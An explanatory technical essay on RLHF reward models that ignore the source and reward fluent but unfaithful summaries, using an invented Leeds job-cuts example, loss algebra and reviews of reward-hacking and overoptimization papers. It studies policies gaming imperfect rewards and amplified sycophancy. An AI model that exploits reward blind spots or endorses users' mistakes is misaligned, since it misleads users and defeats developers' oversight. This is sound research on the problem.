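# Reward models that ignore the input and reward fluent but unfaithful text

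## Reward models, sources and faithful text

A reward model is trained to score a language model's output for a given input. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score higher. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several stages in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant.

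The input is everything the output must respond to. It is sometimes only a question, but it often includes a source, which is the document or passages the output should be based on, such as a news article to summarize or pages that a search tool fetched. When there is a source, a good output reads well and makes only claims that the source supports. A person can judge how well the output reads from the output alone, but has to compare it with the source to judge whether its claims are supported. If a reward model's score depends mostly on how well the output reads, training toward that score favors fluent text that the source does not support.

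### Faithful and true

An output is faithful if the source supports every claim in it, whether or not those claims are true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example of a claim that is true but unfaithful. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the article never mentions the year. The one-line summary that a journalist wrote for the article also added the year. In a starker example from *FaithBench* (2024), a summary that calls water odorless is true but unfaithful if the passage states that water has a smell.

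Researchers often use "hallucination" for two kinds of failure, which causes confusion. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucination, which contradicts real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucination, which contradicts the supplied text or adds to it.

Researchers disagree about whether a true addition to a summary is a fault. Maynez and colleagues would accept one that improves the summary, since human writers often bring in background knowledge. But over 90% of the additions their annotators found in the summaries were wrong, which weakens the case for accepting them. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic measures of consistency, takes the strict view and ignores outside knowledge, because judging whether something is true in the world depends on what the person judging knows and believes. The strict definition is more useful for scoring because a scorer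 needs only the source to apply it. It still counts paraphrases, and anything a reader can infer from the source, as faithful.

Everything that follows uses one invented example, which consists of a source and four attempted summaries of it. The source is: "The Leeds plant cut 120 of its 900 jobs in March. Managers blamed energy prices."

| Output | Text | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Leeds plant shed 120 jobs in March, its second round of cuts in a year, and managers blamed energy prices. | No |
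| B | In March a plant in Leeds lost more than one in eight of its jobs, which its managers put down to the cost of energy. | Yes |
| C | The Leeds plant cut 120 of its 900 jobs in March. | Yes |
| D | The plant made changes. | Yes |

Output A is fluent but adds a second round of cuts that may or may not have happened. Output B approximates 120 of 900 (13.3%) as one in eight (12.5%) and is the summary an editor would want. Output C copies the first sentence and leaves out the managers. Output D is unobjectionable but nearly useless as a summary.

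All of these have counterparts in the literature. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) show a model's summary of a business story that reports a fall in profits "for the second year in a row", although the article described one recent decline and a warning from the year before. This is almost the same error as in Output A. They also warn that a reward for consistency alone may drive a model toward copying, as in Output C, or saying less, as in Output D. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) examines whether a measure that counts only the share of supported claims rewards abstention. Output D would get a perfect score on such a measure because the source supports its only claim. The same paper reports that frontier models still leave a non-trivial fraction of their claims ungrounded, so errors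 like the one in Output A are not limited to older systems.

### From comparisons to a score

The classic method for training a reward model comes from summarization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected several summaries of each of many Reddit posts, some written by people and some by models. They asked paid labelers which of two summaries of the same post was better, and gathered 64,832 such comparisons. Then they took a language model that could already summarize, added a small layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict the labelers' choices. An earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), used much the same sequence of human choices, reward model and reinforcement learning.

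The reward model processes the post and the summary together, so it has access to the source. The training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss. The model learns which of two outputs for the same input people tend to pick, and it can use any cue that separates preferred outputs from rejected ones, including cues that are visible without the post.

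The labels are also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room, but the labelers agreed with the researchers on only 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The method still worked. People preferred the summaries of a model trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had learned only by imitation.

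A judge does the same job without this special training. It is a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare outputs in words or digits. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes pointwise scoring, where each output gets its own mark, from pairwise scoring, where the scorer picks the better of two. Reward models mostly work pointwise, and judges do either. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt for chat answers, in which the judge receives a user's question and two answers and must give an explanation followed by a verdict. The qualities it lists include accuracy, depth and level of detail. The prompt has no separate place for a source, which is reasonable for chat, but if a developer reused it for summaries, the judge could wrongly favor Output A because it has more detail than Output B.

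Judges are popular because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a judge's costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and a model's labels have the reverse. Exchanging noise for bias is a drawback in training, because random noise tends to average out over many comparisons and a consistent bias does not.

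### A scorer without the source

Suppose a scorer receives only the output, and the Leeds source is replaced with this one: "The Leeds plant cut 120 of its 1,200 jobs in March, its second round of cuts in a year. Managers blamed energy prices." Output A is now entirely faithful, and output B is wrong because 120 of 1,200 is one in ten. Yet both scores stay the same, because the scorer's input hasn't changed. If it ranks B above A, that ranking is right for the original source but wrong for the new one. Without the source, the scorer has no basis for preferring B to A.

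If phrases like "its second round of cuts in a year" were usually made up in the training data, a scorer that ignores the source might still learn to mark them down wherever they appear. That would help on average, but it would penalize the faithful summary of the new source as heavily as the unfaithful summary of the old one. The scorer might equally learn to favor A, if labelers liked the extra context and seldom checked it.

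Reward models used in practice do receive the input, so a model that ignores it completely is an extreme case. The useful quantity is the response-only reward, the part of a score that stays the same when the input changes. A reward model can receive a long article and still give a score that consists almost entirely of response-only reward.

### How the score changes the text

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the language model. The developer draws n outputs for one input, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the scorer gives higher scores to more detailed outputs, best-of-4 on the four Leeds outputs returns Output A. Rejection sampling also trains the language model on the outputs it selects, typically after drawing 10 to 30 or more per input.

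Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, which is called the policy. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes the output's tokens (words or pieces of words) more probable if the score was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. Algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected score. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an extra network, the value model, to predict the coming reward at each token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead samples a group of outputs for the same input and compares each score with the group's average, which saves the memory that another large model would take up.

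In a made-up example, a scorer gives Output A 3 points, B 2, C 1 and D −2. GRPO subtracts the average, 1, and divides by the standard deviation, about 1.9, which gives A 1.1, B 0.5, C 0 and D −1.6. It applies each output's result to every token in that output. The eight words in Output A about a second round of cuts are therefore reinforced as strongly as the accurate words around them, and more strongly than anything in Output B.

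Most RLHF systems, Lambert reports, also apply a KL penalty, a training cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of its starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximize for input x and output y is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

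where r is the reward model's score, π the probability under the current policy, π₀ the probability under the starting model, and β a number that the developer chooses. An output that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses 2.3β points. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one style of answer, and it keeps outputs close to the kind that the reward model met in its own training.

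Neither reason concerns the source. The penalty measures distance from the starting model, so if that model already wrote summaries like Output A, staying close to it preserves that tendency. The coefficient β controls optimization pressure, meaning how hard the procedure selects or trains outputs for a higher score. A smaller β raises the pressure, as do more training steps or a larger n in best-of-n.

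### Reward hacking

Optimization pressure matters because the score is a proxy for what people want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Skalse et al. call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant and so gives no guidance. This result rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that any particular training run will go wrong, and they do find unhackable pairs of rewards for narrower sets of policies.

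*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines "poor" relative to the starting policy: hacking has happened when the optimized policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. In its traffic example, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed block a highway on-ramp, which keeps highway traffic moving but leaves the cars on the ramp stuck. Under this definition, hacking happens during optimization, whereas neglect of the input is a property of the reward model. A policy that wrote Output A both before and after training has therefore not hacked its reward model, even if that model never used the source, but a policy that switched from Output B to Output A while its score rose may well have.

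Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem in RLHF to compressing many human concerns into one number. Optimization then finds features that are easy to produce and that reliably won approval, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that hacking can arise when a finished model is in use as well as in training, so best-of-n sampling does not avoid the problem.

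One way to look for this failure is to score the policy with a second reward model that it wasn't optimized against. Lambert describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the two. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This method catches quirks of a single reward model, but it would probably miss the problem if both models ignored the source, because both scores would rise together. Two models trained on similar labels can share that weakness.

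### Checks that use the source

The obvious remedy is to add a reward component whose score depends on the source. An entailment check is a classifier that estimates whether the source implies the output or one of its sentences. It is meant to withhold reward from additions like the one in Output A. A QA check has the same purpose. As the survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes, it asks questions about the output and compares the answers found in the output with those found in the source.

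Such a check can reject good text. A crude one might reject Output B because "one in eight" doesn't appear in the Leeds source. The check can also accept some kinds of unfaithful or worthless output. Outputs C and D should pass both checks, which is correct as far as faithfulness is concerned. A few mistakes of either kind may do little harm when the check only measures finished summaries. But when the check determines reward, training pushes the policy toward whatever the check accepts.

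Two questions remain. How much do learned scorers, both reward models and judges, ignore the input in practice? If developers add a check to correct for this, does it still distinguish B from A, C and D after a policy has trained against it?

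## Theory: what the training objectives permit

Both questions can be partly answered with algebra, without training a model. The reward model's loss determines which scorers are perfect on a set of comparisons, and some of these scorers ignore the source. The policy's objective determines which policy is best under a given check, and that policy can be less faithful than the initial policy.

### The pairwise loss

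Reward models that learn from comparisons mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. For an input x, a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, the training loss, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

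The function σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. At a gap of 0, the reward model gives the preferred output a 50% chance of winning, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. At a gap of 2, the chance is 88% and the loss is 0.127. If the model instead scores the preferred output 2 points lower than the other, the chance is 12% and the loss is 2.127. The loss keeps shrinking as the preferred output's score rises relative to the other, but it never reaches zero.

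The input x appears in the formula, but both scores in a comparison use the same x, so no term compares an output's score under one input with its score under another.

### A perfect fit without the source

Suppose that every output in the training data occurs with only one input. Then for any reward model r, even an ideal one that checks each claim against the source, there is a scorer that depends only on the output and has the same training loss. This scorer is s(y) = r(x_y, y), where x_y is the one input that y occurs with. It gives every output in the data the same reward as r does, so the difference in reward is also the same for every comparison.

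A response-only scorer can also bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. If it gives every preferred output a score of t and every rejected output −t, the loss on each comparison is ln(1 + e⁻²ᵗ), which approaches zero as t grows. A slightly weaker condition than the one above is enough for this. Each pair of outputs needs to occur under only one input, and the preferences must not form a cycle across inputs (A over B for one source, B over C for another, C over A for a third). A cycle requires outputs to recur, which long outputs seldom do.

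*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about real preference data. There are far more possible responses than any dataset contains, so each comparison typically involves a different pair of responses. The loss falls as long as the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens in each pair, even if the reward model ignores the prompts completely.

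The scorer s is a lookup table, so it would be useless on new outputs. A shortcut that matters in practice has to be a feature that new outputs share. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if preferred responses across a dataset tend to be detailed or polite, pairwise training may raise the weight on these features even where they are irrelevant. On math problems, the reward model may then rely on how detailed a solution is, because correctness is harder to learn. Testing on held-out comparisons would probably not expose this, since detail predicts the labels there too.

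The algebra shows only that the loss does not favor a solution that uses the source over one that ignores it. It does not predict which one training will produce. Training labels never fully determine what a learned function does outside the training data, and most learned functions are still useful. A reward model also starts out as a language model that already relates a text to what came before it, so training may find a solution that uses the source about as easily as one that doesn't.

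### One pair of outputs under two sources

The loss does favor a reward model that uses the source when the same two outputs appear under sources that reverse the preference. Outputs A and B are such a pair if labelers check carefully and always prefer the faithful summary, because B is faithful to the original Leeds source and A to the altered one, which has 1,200 jobs and an earlier round of cuts.

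| Scorer | Loss, original source | Loss, altered source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-only, B ahead by 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 1.127 |
| Response-only, no gap | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Uses the source, faithful output ahead by 2 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

If the data contains only the original source, the top and bottom rows are equally good. If it contains both sources in equal numbers, a response-only scorer can do no better than the middle row, which gives both responses the same score. Only a scorer that uses the source can reach a lower loss.

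How much using the source can lower the loss depends on how common the reversals are. If a fraction q of the comparisons on such pairs is reversed, the best reward gap for a response-only model is ln((1 − q)/q). At q = 10%, that leaves an average loss of 0.325. At q = 1%, it leaves 0.056, so using the source can reduce the average loss by at most 0.056, and a few other easy cues in the data could reduce it by more. Ordinary summarization data would contain almost no exact reversals, because a summary of one article is hardly ever a candidate summary of another.

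A developer can deliberately add reversed comparisons, but this does not guarantee that the reward model will use the prompt. Mao and colleagues built such comparisons by appending a request for a very long or very short answer to the prompt and swapping the labels. A reward model trained in the ordinary way on both the original and reversed comparisons still based its scores mainly on the response. Minimizing the loss would have required using the prompt, but a finite training run stops well short of the minimum.

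### Adding a constant for each input

The pairwise loss leaves something else undetermined that is easy to confuse with neglect of the source. Take any function c of the input alone and add it to every score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Both outputs in a comparison have the same input, so c(x) cancels and the loss doesn't change. The constant can therefore be different for every input, whereas in Lambert's remark it was the same for the whole dataset. Rafailov and colleagues show that r and r′ imply the same preferences and, under a KL penalty, the same optimal policy. Best-of-n also picks the same output with either, and GRPO removes c(x) when it subtracts the group's average.

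The offset starts to matter when someone compares scores across inputs. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies a case where a developer scores responses to many prompts and keeps the best 30% of the whole pool as training data. An offset then moves all of a prompt's responses in or out of the selection together. Subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but it made the selected responses less helpful for all six of the paper's main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Training a reward model on absolute ratings constrains the offset more, because the loss penalizes scores at the wrong level.

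Neglect of the source is a different defect. Suppose a scorer gives s(y) + c(x), where s is 1 for Output A and 3 for Output B, and c is 0 for the original Leeds source and −4 for the altered one. The scores are 1 and 3 under the original source and −3 and −1 under the altered one. The scorer ranks B above A by two points both times, and it would train the same policy as s alone. But a tester who checked only whether scores change with the source would call it highly sensitive, because every score moved by four points. A test for neglect therefore has to measure the gap between outputs as well as the scores themselves.

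Modrzejewski and Radzikowski add that the invariance does not predict how much a trained reward model will lower the score of a response paired with the wrong prompt. The loss allows a large reduction, a small one or none.

### The best policy for a given reward

Now fix the reward, wherever it came from, and train a policy against it. For a single input, the objective with a KL penalty is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

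with both sums over all possible outputs. The solution is the starting policy with every probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Z is there to make the probabilities add up to one. To see that π* is best, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Put this into J(π). The terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

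J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π*(y)]

The last sum is the KL divergence of π from π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so J is largest at π = π*. Rafailov and colleagues take this result from earlier work and use it to derive a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

In this solution, training multiplies the odds of one output against another by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.05, a reward difference of only 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output by e², about 7.4. Two outputs with equal rewards keep their original odds, however hard the developer optimizes.

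### A check that accepts some unfaithful outputs

Suppose that a model's summaries, before any training against a check, divide up like this:

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 60% | 5% |
| Unfaithful | 10% | 25% |

Suppose 35% of a model's summaries are unfaithful, and a check catches most of them. It accepts 70% of all summaries, made up of 60% that are faithful and 10% that are unfaithful. The reward is 1 for an accepted summary and 0 for a rejected one. As β, the weight of the KL penalty, approaches zero, the rejected summaries disappear from the trained policy. The accepted ones all have the same reward, so the ratio of faithful to unfaithful stays at 60 to 10. The unfaithful share falls from 35% to 10/70, or 14.3%, and further training on this reward doesn't lower it. Meanwhile the average reward reaches 1, the maximum, which a developer watching the training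 curve could take as a sign that the problem is solved.

The same limit applies to anyone who draws samples and keeps what a check accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives it in general form: the accuracy among accepted outputs is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of outputs that are good to begin with, T the share of good outputs that the check accepts, and F the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Here p is 0.65, T is 0.923 and F is 0.286, which gives 85.7%. Optimization pressure does not appear in the formula. A developer can raise the limit only with a better starting model or a check with a lower ratio of F to T.

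Running a noisy check several times and taking a majority vote can make the check worse, because voting removes random errors but reinforces consistent ones. In a counterexample from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 40% of the outputs are right, and a single call of the check accepts 90% of those. It accepts 60% of the wrong outputs with probability 0.75 each and the rest with probability 0.05 each, so it accepts 47% of the wrong outputs overall. A majority vote over very many calls accepts 60% of the wrong outputs, because it almost always accepts the first group and rejects the second. The limit on accuracy therefore drops from 56.1% to 50.0%.

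The 14.3% is also an average, and the share is higher for difficult inputs. With the same T and F, if the model summarizes a long, confusing source faithfully only one time in ten, 74% of the accepted summaries of that source are unfaithful. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes this effect in mathematical reasoning, where an answer that passes only after many failed attempts is more likely to be a false pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found it in code that had to pass unit tests. The model solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes were more likely on the hard tasks that remained.

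### When the blind spot scores highest

A yes/no reward is the mild case. Many checks output a number, and training on that number favors the accepted outputs that score higher. Suppose rejected summaries still get 0, but among accepted summaries, unfaithful ones get 1.0 and faithful ones get 0.9. This could happen because a check might score faithful paraphrases, such as Output B, slightly lower than a sentence that reuses the source's words and changes one detail. The formula for π* then gives the following.

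| β | Unfaithful, yes/no reward | Average reward | Unfaithful, graded reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35% | 0.70 | 35% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 0.98 | 20% | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 1.00 | 31% | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 1.00 | 55% | 0.96 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 1.00 | 96% | 1.00 |

Under the graded reward, light training reduces the unfaithful share to about 20% as the policy moves away from summaries that the check rejects. After that, there is little left to gain from avoiding rejection, and the lead of 0.1 pushes the unfaithful share back up. Once β is below about 0.085, the policy is less faithful than it was before training, which is hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. The average reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when faithfulness starts to fall.

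The KL penalty does little to stop this, because the starting model already wrote accepted unfaithful summaries one time in ten. At β = 0.05 the policy has moved 0.8 nats from its start (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and a policy that wrote only accepted unfaithful summaries would be just ln 10, or 2.3 nats, away. Best-of-n is similar. With n = 16, 81% of draws contain at least one accepted unfaithful summary, and best-of-n always selects one when it is present.

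Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a theorem that explains why the curve turns. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, but the theorem covers any measurable behavior g. (Their β is an optimization strength, the inverse of the coefficient here, so the formula below is a translation.)

average of g under π* − average of g under π₀ = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

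The covariance is taken over the starting policy's outputs, so training makes a behavior more common exactly when it correlates positively with exp(r/β) in those outputs. Under weak pressure, this reduces to a comparison of average rewards. In the example, the average is 0.83 for faithful summaries and 0.29 for unfaithful ones, so training starts by making the policy more faithful. Under strong pressure, the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the highest scores, which occur in the blind spot. Someone who audits a check by comparing its average scores on good and bad outputs will therefore miss the problem.

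Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward, which the theorem takes as given, back to the labelers' preferences. They show that if these preferences fit the Bradley–Terry form, the bad kind of output gets a higher average reward than the good kind exactly when the labelers' average log-odds of preferring it are positive. This can differ from which kind they choose more often. Suppose labelers choose the bad output 60% of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time on the rest. They choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward favors the good kind. For faithfulness, this means that a few flagrant errors that labelers always catch can outweigh many subtle ones that they mildly prefer.

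For each of many factual questions, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 responses that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n made endorsement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theorem predicts. This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence about how often it causes trouble, because the researchers told the model which kind of response to write, and an ordinary policy's responses may score differently. The experiments also concern a different failure from neglect of the input, since a reward model has to use the prompt to favor responses that agree with it.

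They derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for the bad behavior just large enough to keep it from becoming more common, but they did not test it. The remedy needs a detector, and they warn that optimizing against a noisy one risks exploiting its systematic errors. A developer who adds an entailment check to a reward model faces the same risk.

### Curves from trained models

The pattern of improvement followed by decline was familiar long before this theorem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with models from the GPT-3 series. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, played the part of the labelers. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion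 parameters, on the results. Then they optimized policies against the proxies and watched the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and then falls. The researchers chose that curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy and acted much like early stopping, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement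 learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues also considered why the gold score falls. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimizing it would waste some effort on the noise, but the gold score would still rise. They mainly suspect that optimized outputs leave the range in which the proxy learned its rules, such as a rule that longer answers are better. They add that one can also think of this as the proxy failing to depend on relevant features, and for a summary the source is among the most relevant. The example with the graded check shows that this failure can occur even when outputs stay in the familiar range, since its policy only writes the kinds of summaries it wrote at the start.

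The gold model has the same weakness as the second reward model in the Anthropic experiment, because it is also a learned scorer and may neglect the source. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that labelers may choose options that only appear to match what they want, and say their setup does not capture it.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a gold model of 70 billion parameters to study how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, would raise the value of this formula by only about 40%. The formula closely fitted their experiments for proxies of three sizes and for both exact and noisy labels. The proof treats the true rewards of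 different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and they left human preferences and actual policy training for later work.

In that theory, the proxy's errors come from having too little data, so more comparisons always help, though slowly. More comparisons may not help a reward model that ignores the source. If no pair of responses in the data changes order when the source changes, a model that scores only the response can fit a million comparisons as well as a thousand.

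### Heavy tails and dependent errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when a KL penalty is enough to make an imperfect reward safe. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. Whether the penalty is enough depends first on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

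If the reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward by exploiting rare, enormous errors while staying close to the starting model. Suppose that one in a hundred million of the starting model's outputs gets a mistaken reward of 10,000. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand gains about 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.01 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors there are policies with an average reward as high as one likes, a KL divergence as small as one likes, and no more true value than the starting model, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without bound.

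The public reward models tested look light-tailed. A direct search for token sequences with extreme scores also found little to exploit: using the best one 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by only a few hundredths of a point. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophe, which seems reassuring for an entailment check whose output lies between 0 and 1.

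The graded check above is also bounded, but it still leads to a policy that is 96% unfaithful, because its errors are not independent of faithfulness. The errors that inflate its scores most all fall on unfaithful summaries, so selecting for error means selecting for unfaithfulness. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. They also show that it is not enough for the reward to be right on average at every level of quality. If the true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is noisy for outputs of middling value and zero for all others, the reward meets this condition. Selecting for extreme rewards still returns middling outputs, because only their rewards have enough noise to reach the extremes.

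The assumption that errors are independent of faithfulness is close to the worst one for a reward model that neglects the source. Such a model's errors depend on whether an output contains the kind of unsupported detail that labelers like, and that detail makes the output unfaithful.

### Outputs that the starting model almost never writes

All the results about π* assume that training finds the exact optimum. Real policies have limited capacity, training stops early, and an algorithm such as PPO can reinforce only outputs that it has sampled. The gap between the optimum and real training matters most for rare outputs. Suppose that the check gives 1.0 to some absurd kind of summary that the starting model writes once in a million attempts, and 0.9 to the faithful summaries that it mostly writes. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy writes the absurd kind about seven times in a million. The absurd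 kind becomes more common than the faithful summaries only when β falls below roughly 0.007. At the optimum, a moderate penalty therefore limits rare exploits far better than it limits common faults like Output A's second round of cuts. In practice, a training run might never sample the rare exploit, or it might reach it gradually through intermediate outputs that also score well on the check. The formula for the optimum does not show which will happen.

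The formulas also need numbers that nobody can derive. The floor of 14.3% came from invented shares. For a real check, the shares depend on what the check accepts from the policy being trained, on the sources used, at that stage of the run. Nobody can derive how much of a trained reward model's score depends only on the response, either. The loss allows anything from none to all of it, so researchers have to train reward models and measure.

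## Training experiments that measure and correct neglect of the input

To find out how much a reward model uses its input, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, deleted parts of the input and measured how far accuracy fell. Mao and colleagues instead replaced the input and checked whether the model still preferred the same output. Both groups then changed the training to make the reward model depend more on its input.

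### Deleting the conversation

Dou and colleagues trained a reward model from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B on about 161,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Each comparison has a conversation and two candidate replies, one of which a person preferred as more helpful or less harmful. The researchers then tested the reward model on held-out comparisons, deleting more and more of the conversation from the beginning while keeping both replies intact.

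| Share of the conversation deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Guessing gives 50%. The model beats that by 22 points with the full conversation and by 18.5 points with only the last tenth of it. Dou and colleagues conclude that the model learned a shortcut and often relies mostly on the reply.

The curve does not fully support that conclusion. Because the deletion starts at the beginning, the text that survives longest is the user's latest message, which is usually what the reply has to answer. In a conversation of 300 tokens, the last tenth is 30 tokens, enough for a short question. Dou and colleagues also split long conversations into ten equal parts and had GPT-4o label the parts that mattered for judging the replies. Relevant parts turned up throughout, but most often near the end. Consistent with this, accuracy falls by 6.6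 points when the deleted share rises from 90% to 97%, nearly twice as much as it falls over the first 90%.

Some of the remaining accuracy is also legitimate. A rude or incoherent reply is worse than a polite and sensible one in nearly any conversation, so a person who saw only the replies would often choose correctly. The curve shows that this reward model can stay accurate with little of the early conversation, but not that the reply alone decides its score. Deleting from the end, or deleting only the relevant parts, would have been a better test. Still, scoring from the last few lines would do more damage in summarization, where the facts a summary has to match can be anywhere in the source.

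### Where the model's attention goes

Dou and colleagues also examined the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes when a transformer updates its representation of a token. They measured the weights for the last token because the model computes the reward from that token's representation. Averaged over the layers in their chart, about 75% of the last token's attention goes to two special tokens, one that opens the text and one that separates the conversation from the reply. About 15% goes to the conversation and about 10% to the reply.

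The conversation as a whole gets more attention than the reply, though each fifth of it gets less. This is hard to square with a model that judges mainly by the reply, even though the paper describes the conversation's share as small.

Attention weights are weak evidence of whether a reward model uses the conversation. The separator and the reply's tokens come after the conversation, so their representations can contain a summary of what the user said. The last token can therefore use the conversation without attending to it directly. It can also attend to a passage that has no effect on the score.

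Dou and colleagues report that on RMB, a benchmark from outside the training data, the model attends more to the conversation when it judges correctly. But their charts can't show this, because the attention values within the conversation add up to about 1 for both correct and incorrect judgments. The charts can show a difference in which parts of the conversation get attention, but not in how much the conversation gets overall.

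### Editing the conversation

The edited conversations are more direct evidence. In one, a user planning a plant-based diet asks for tips, and a reply about meal prepping and new recipes scores 3.06. Dou and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that the user instead asks for other ways to reduce their environmental impact. The same reply no longer answers the question but still scores 2.91.

In the other, a user who needs a computer for work and browsing asks for laptops suitable for everyday office work. A reply that lists three gaming laptops scores 1.52. When the final request becomes "a few more laptops", the score rises to 2.36, although the user's earlier message about work and browsing is still there. The reward model clearly used the input, but it responded to the last message and gave too little weight to an earlier one, as the deletion curve also suggests.

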